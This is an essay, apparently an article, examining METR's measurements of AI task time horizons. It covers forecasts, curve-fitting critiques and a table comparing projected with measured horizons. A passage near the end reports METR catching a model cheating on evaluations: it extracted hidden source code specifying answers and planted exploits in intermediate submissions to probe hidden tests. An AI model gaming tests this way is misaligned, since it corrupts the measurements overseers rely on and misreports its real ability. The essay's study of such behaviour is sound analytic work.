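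Other evidence from 2026 fits these results. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November report criticized their agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". But METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

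Models are getting better at judgment too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But two verbal ratings a year apart don't give a doubling time. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

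## Can the doubling trend be used to predict future AI?

METR has results for software tasks on models released from 2019 to 2026, but it has barely begun to measure trends on tasks that need judgment. Marcus objects to forecasts based on the software results for two reasons. In 2025, he and Davis argued that the graph's vertical axis has no clear meaning, so a forecast could come true and still leave people not knowing what to expect. In May 2026, he argued that the doubling will end.

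In the May post, Marcus used the "trillion pound baby fallacy" first against a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030, then against METR's graph. He names several things that could stop the growth, but gives no date for any of them. Energy or chips might run short. Developers have been building tools aimed at software benchmarks, and that may stop producing gains. Formal verification, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, may help less with less formal problems. Current methods may also never fix some weaknesses, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and poor reasoning about how the world works.

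The baby analogy is weaker than it looks. We know a baby's growth will slow because we know how much adults weigh, but nobody knows the highest possible time horizon. Unlike a weight, a horizon can also grow many times larger after a small gain in reliability. If an agent must get every step of a task right and has an independent 99% chance on each step, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its success rate per step by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, increases that tenfold to about 693 steps, and an agent that never failed would have an infinite horizon.

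METR's tasks are more complicated than this example, since agents can often notice and correct a mistake. Still, the example shows how task length can keep growing exponentially while the underlying skill improves by smaller and smaller amounts. In his January note for METR, Kwa thinks there is a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, in which case growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential.

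### METR's forecast and the shape of the curve

METR's conditional forecast from 2025 was that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, and in January 2026 Kwa still put the date at 2030. Any such projection depends on the type of curve. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes every year, an exponential multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year, and a hyperbolic curve accelerates until it reaches infinity on a particular date. METR compared the three on models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fit much better. On the graph's logarithmic axis, only exponential growth makes a straight line. Steady gains would flatten out, so a commenter on Marcus's post was wrong to think that the axis makes steady, incremental gains look exponential.

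METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. It rejected this curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing, and because tiny changes in data from only the early part of the curve can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Growth that was going to level off in 2028 could look just like an exponential in 2025.

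### A model in which growth levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) proposed a mathematical version of this doubt. They first fitted a single S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had concluded from its earlier data that the inflection point was far in the future.

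They then split each model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, which comes mainly from its size and training data, and r is the quality of its reasoning, or how well it works through a problem in steps. Developers began to train explicitly for reasoning with OpenAI's o1 models in late 2024, and r is zero for models without that training. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because they think reasoning amplifies the base model's ability.

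They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Reasoning began to drive progress just as improvement in the base models was slowing, so two separate periods of growth looked like one long exponential. Without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, overall ability would level off.

Ge and colleagues also proved a general result about a simplified model that multiplies several identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then grows by a shrinking percentage and levels off after the last one.

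Ge and colleagues' single S-curve appears to fit far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its line to the horizon's logarithm. An error of five minutes therefore counts as much for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds at most, as for a model with a horizon of two hours, so the fit depends almost entirely on the few most recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

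Later models have gone well past the single curve. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in early June 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the ceiling should be under four hours. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

The two-part model gave nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off. Both projections were too low by then. Continuing the seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute time horizon gives about five hours in July 2026, but METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in May. The doubling time can only get longer in the simplified model, while METR's measurements show it getting shorter.

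Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. A defender could also say that the breakthrough their model requires has since arrived. But Ge and colleagues don't specify what would count as a breakthrough, so a defender could explain almost any continued growth that way.

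### How the forecasts have done

The table compares METR's 50% horizons with two projections that start in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with a horizon of 59 minutes. In one, the horizon doubles every seven months, the rate METR found in its 2025 paper. In the other, it doubles every 3.6 months. All figures in the table are in hours.

| Model | Release | METR's estimate | 7-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
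|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 | 6.5 | 38 |

The last estimate comes from METR's November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues added a suite of longer tasks called TH2. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold per year, compared with a little over threefold in the original paper.

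METR calculated the 3.6-month doubling time after seeing how the models did, so the close match with that column isn't a successful forecast. The actual prediction used a seven-month doubling time, and by September 2026 it was too low by a factor of about six. METR's 2025 blog post predicted that agents would take two to four years to reach week-long tasks, but on software and research tasks they took a year and a half.

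Experts who knew the data well also guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the leading model's time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software already seemed "much too conservative."

Measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval, horizons still doubled about every five months in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, but they would have to be about six times too long to bring GPT-6 Astra back to the seven-month trend.

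The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes on METR's scale doesn't explain the recent speed-up either. It exaggerates progress in the years when leading models were passing through that range, but all the models in the table are above it. Correcting the scale would therefore make the speed-up look sharper.

METR originally forecast that models would reach a one-month horizon of 167 hours in late 2028 at the earliest, which critics in 2025 thought too bold. From 40 hours in September 2026, that horizon is only about two doublings away. Models would reach it in spring 2027 at the recent pace, or around the end of 2027 if the doubling time went back to seven months. For METR's earliest date to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about a year, which is the kind of slowdown that Marcus expects.

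### Tools, scaling and the source of the gains

Marcus also argues that much of the recent progress probably came from better scaffolds and from adding symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. He sees this as a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. If he is right, progress is harder to extrapolate, because giving a model a tool it lacked produces a large gain only once, as in Davis's word-counting example.

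But the agents on METR's graph could already run programs in March 2025, so access to tools can't explain much of the growth since then, although models may have become much better at using them. Better scaffolds may explain some of the growth, since METR chooses a suitable one for each model and sometimes uses developers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex.

The evidence better supports a broader version of Marcus's claim, that recent gains depend on being able to check answers automatically. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, and programs can easily check answers in them. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models have to solve without outside tools, though Epoch AI warns that it had too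 little early data to be sure of detecting a change. These results are a reason to doubt that other kinds of work will follow METR's trend, but they aren't evidence that software progress is about to slow.

In May, Marcus was also reassured by a graph by Naam in which Mythos was not far above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR later found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as before. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

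The baby analogy leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which could shorten the doubling time further. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so outsiders can't judge how firmly it rules out the limits Marcus has in mind.

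### The tweet from 2025

Marcus and Davis mocked a tweet predicting that AI would do messy tasks of over an hour within 12 months. That deadline passed in spring 2026. By then the best models had time horizons of 12 hours or more on METR's software tasks, so the prediction would have been too cautious if it had been about well-defined programming.

The tweet's prediction was wrong for messy work. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents were still failing most of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers delegated to them, even though someone had thought those tasks worth giving to an agent. The person who wrote the tweet had applied a trend measured on tidy tasks to messy ones, which Marcus and Davis had warned against.

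Their proposed "strawberry" test was a poor one, though. AI abilities are so uneven that a model can fail a ten-second exercise and still complete a day of programming, and later models did complete such work.

### How far the line can be extended

A trend that has held for seven years could still end next year, and METR is becoming less able to detect such a change. Its first test suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that leading models reached in 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite and narrowed the uncertainty (METR, 2026). For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and no task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

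In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the graph might soon be obsolete. METR's notice also largely supports Wildeford's remark that Mythos had "broken" the graph, at least at the 50% success rate. Using the 80% rate instead, as Marcus suggests, helps less than he implies because METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to all of a model's results. The 80% horizon therefore isn't an independent measurement, and a model's gains on very hard tasks can lower it.

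Barry's analysis for METR shows how sensitive the results have become. He changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it had actually failed some of them. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because without those failures the fitted curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% sooner. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to about a third.

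The choice of tasks matters even more. When Barry removed the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to seven hours 11 minutes, mostly because they included a few RE-Bench problems on which it had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts. If stronger models keep finding more of these shortcuts, the future trend will partly reflect METR's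 scoring rules.

METR also mostly builds tasks that current models fail but that models a year or two later might complete. Kwa acknowledges that this could bias the selection. Tasks that looked hopeless for AI would be less likely to be included, so progress on the suite could look steadier than progress on work in general.

Small differences in the doubling time lead to very different forecasts over long periods. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, five years of seven-month doublings would give a horizon of about eight working years, while 3.6-month doublings would give about 2,000. Forecasters who let the growth rate change face a similar problem. Kwa notes that a model by the AI Futures forecasting group depends on a poorly known number for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing that number can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer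 from 2028 to 2050.

At these lengths, Marcus and Davis's first objection becomes much stronger. METR can say what an eight-hour task is because people have attempted some. Most months-long projects involve working with others, but METR's tasks are self-contained, and none of the ones Kwa discusses involves interacting with another person. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager during a three-year project, or that it could do the whole project alone. He says that METR's tasks don't determine which meaning is right, and that different reasonable ways of extending the suite could produce quite different trends.
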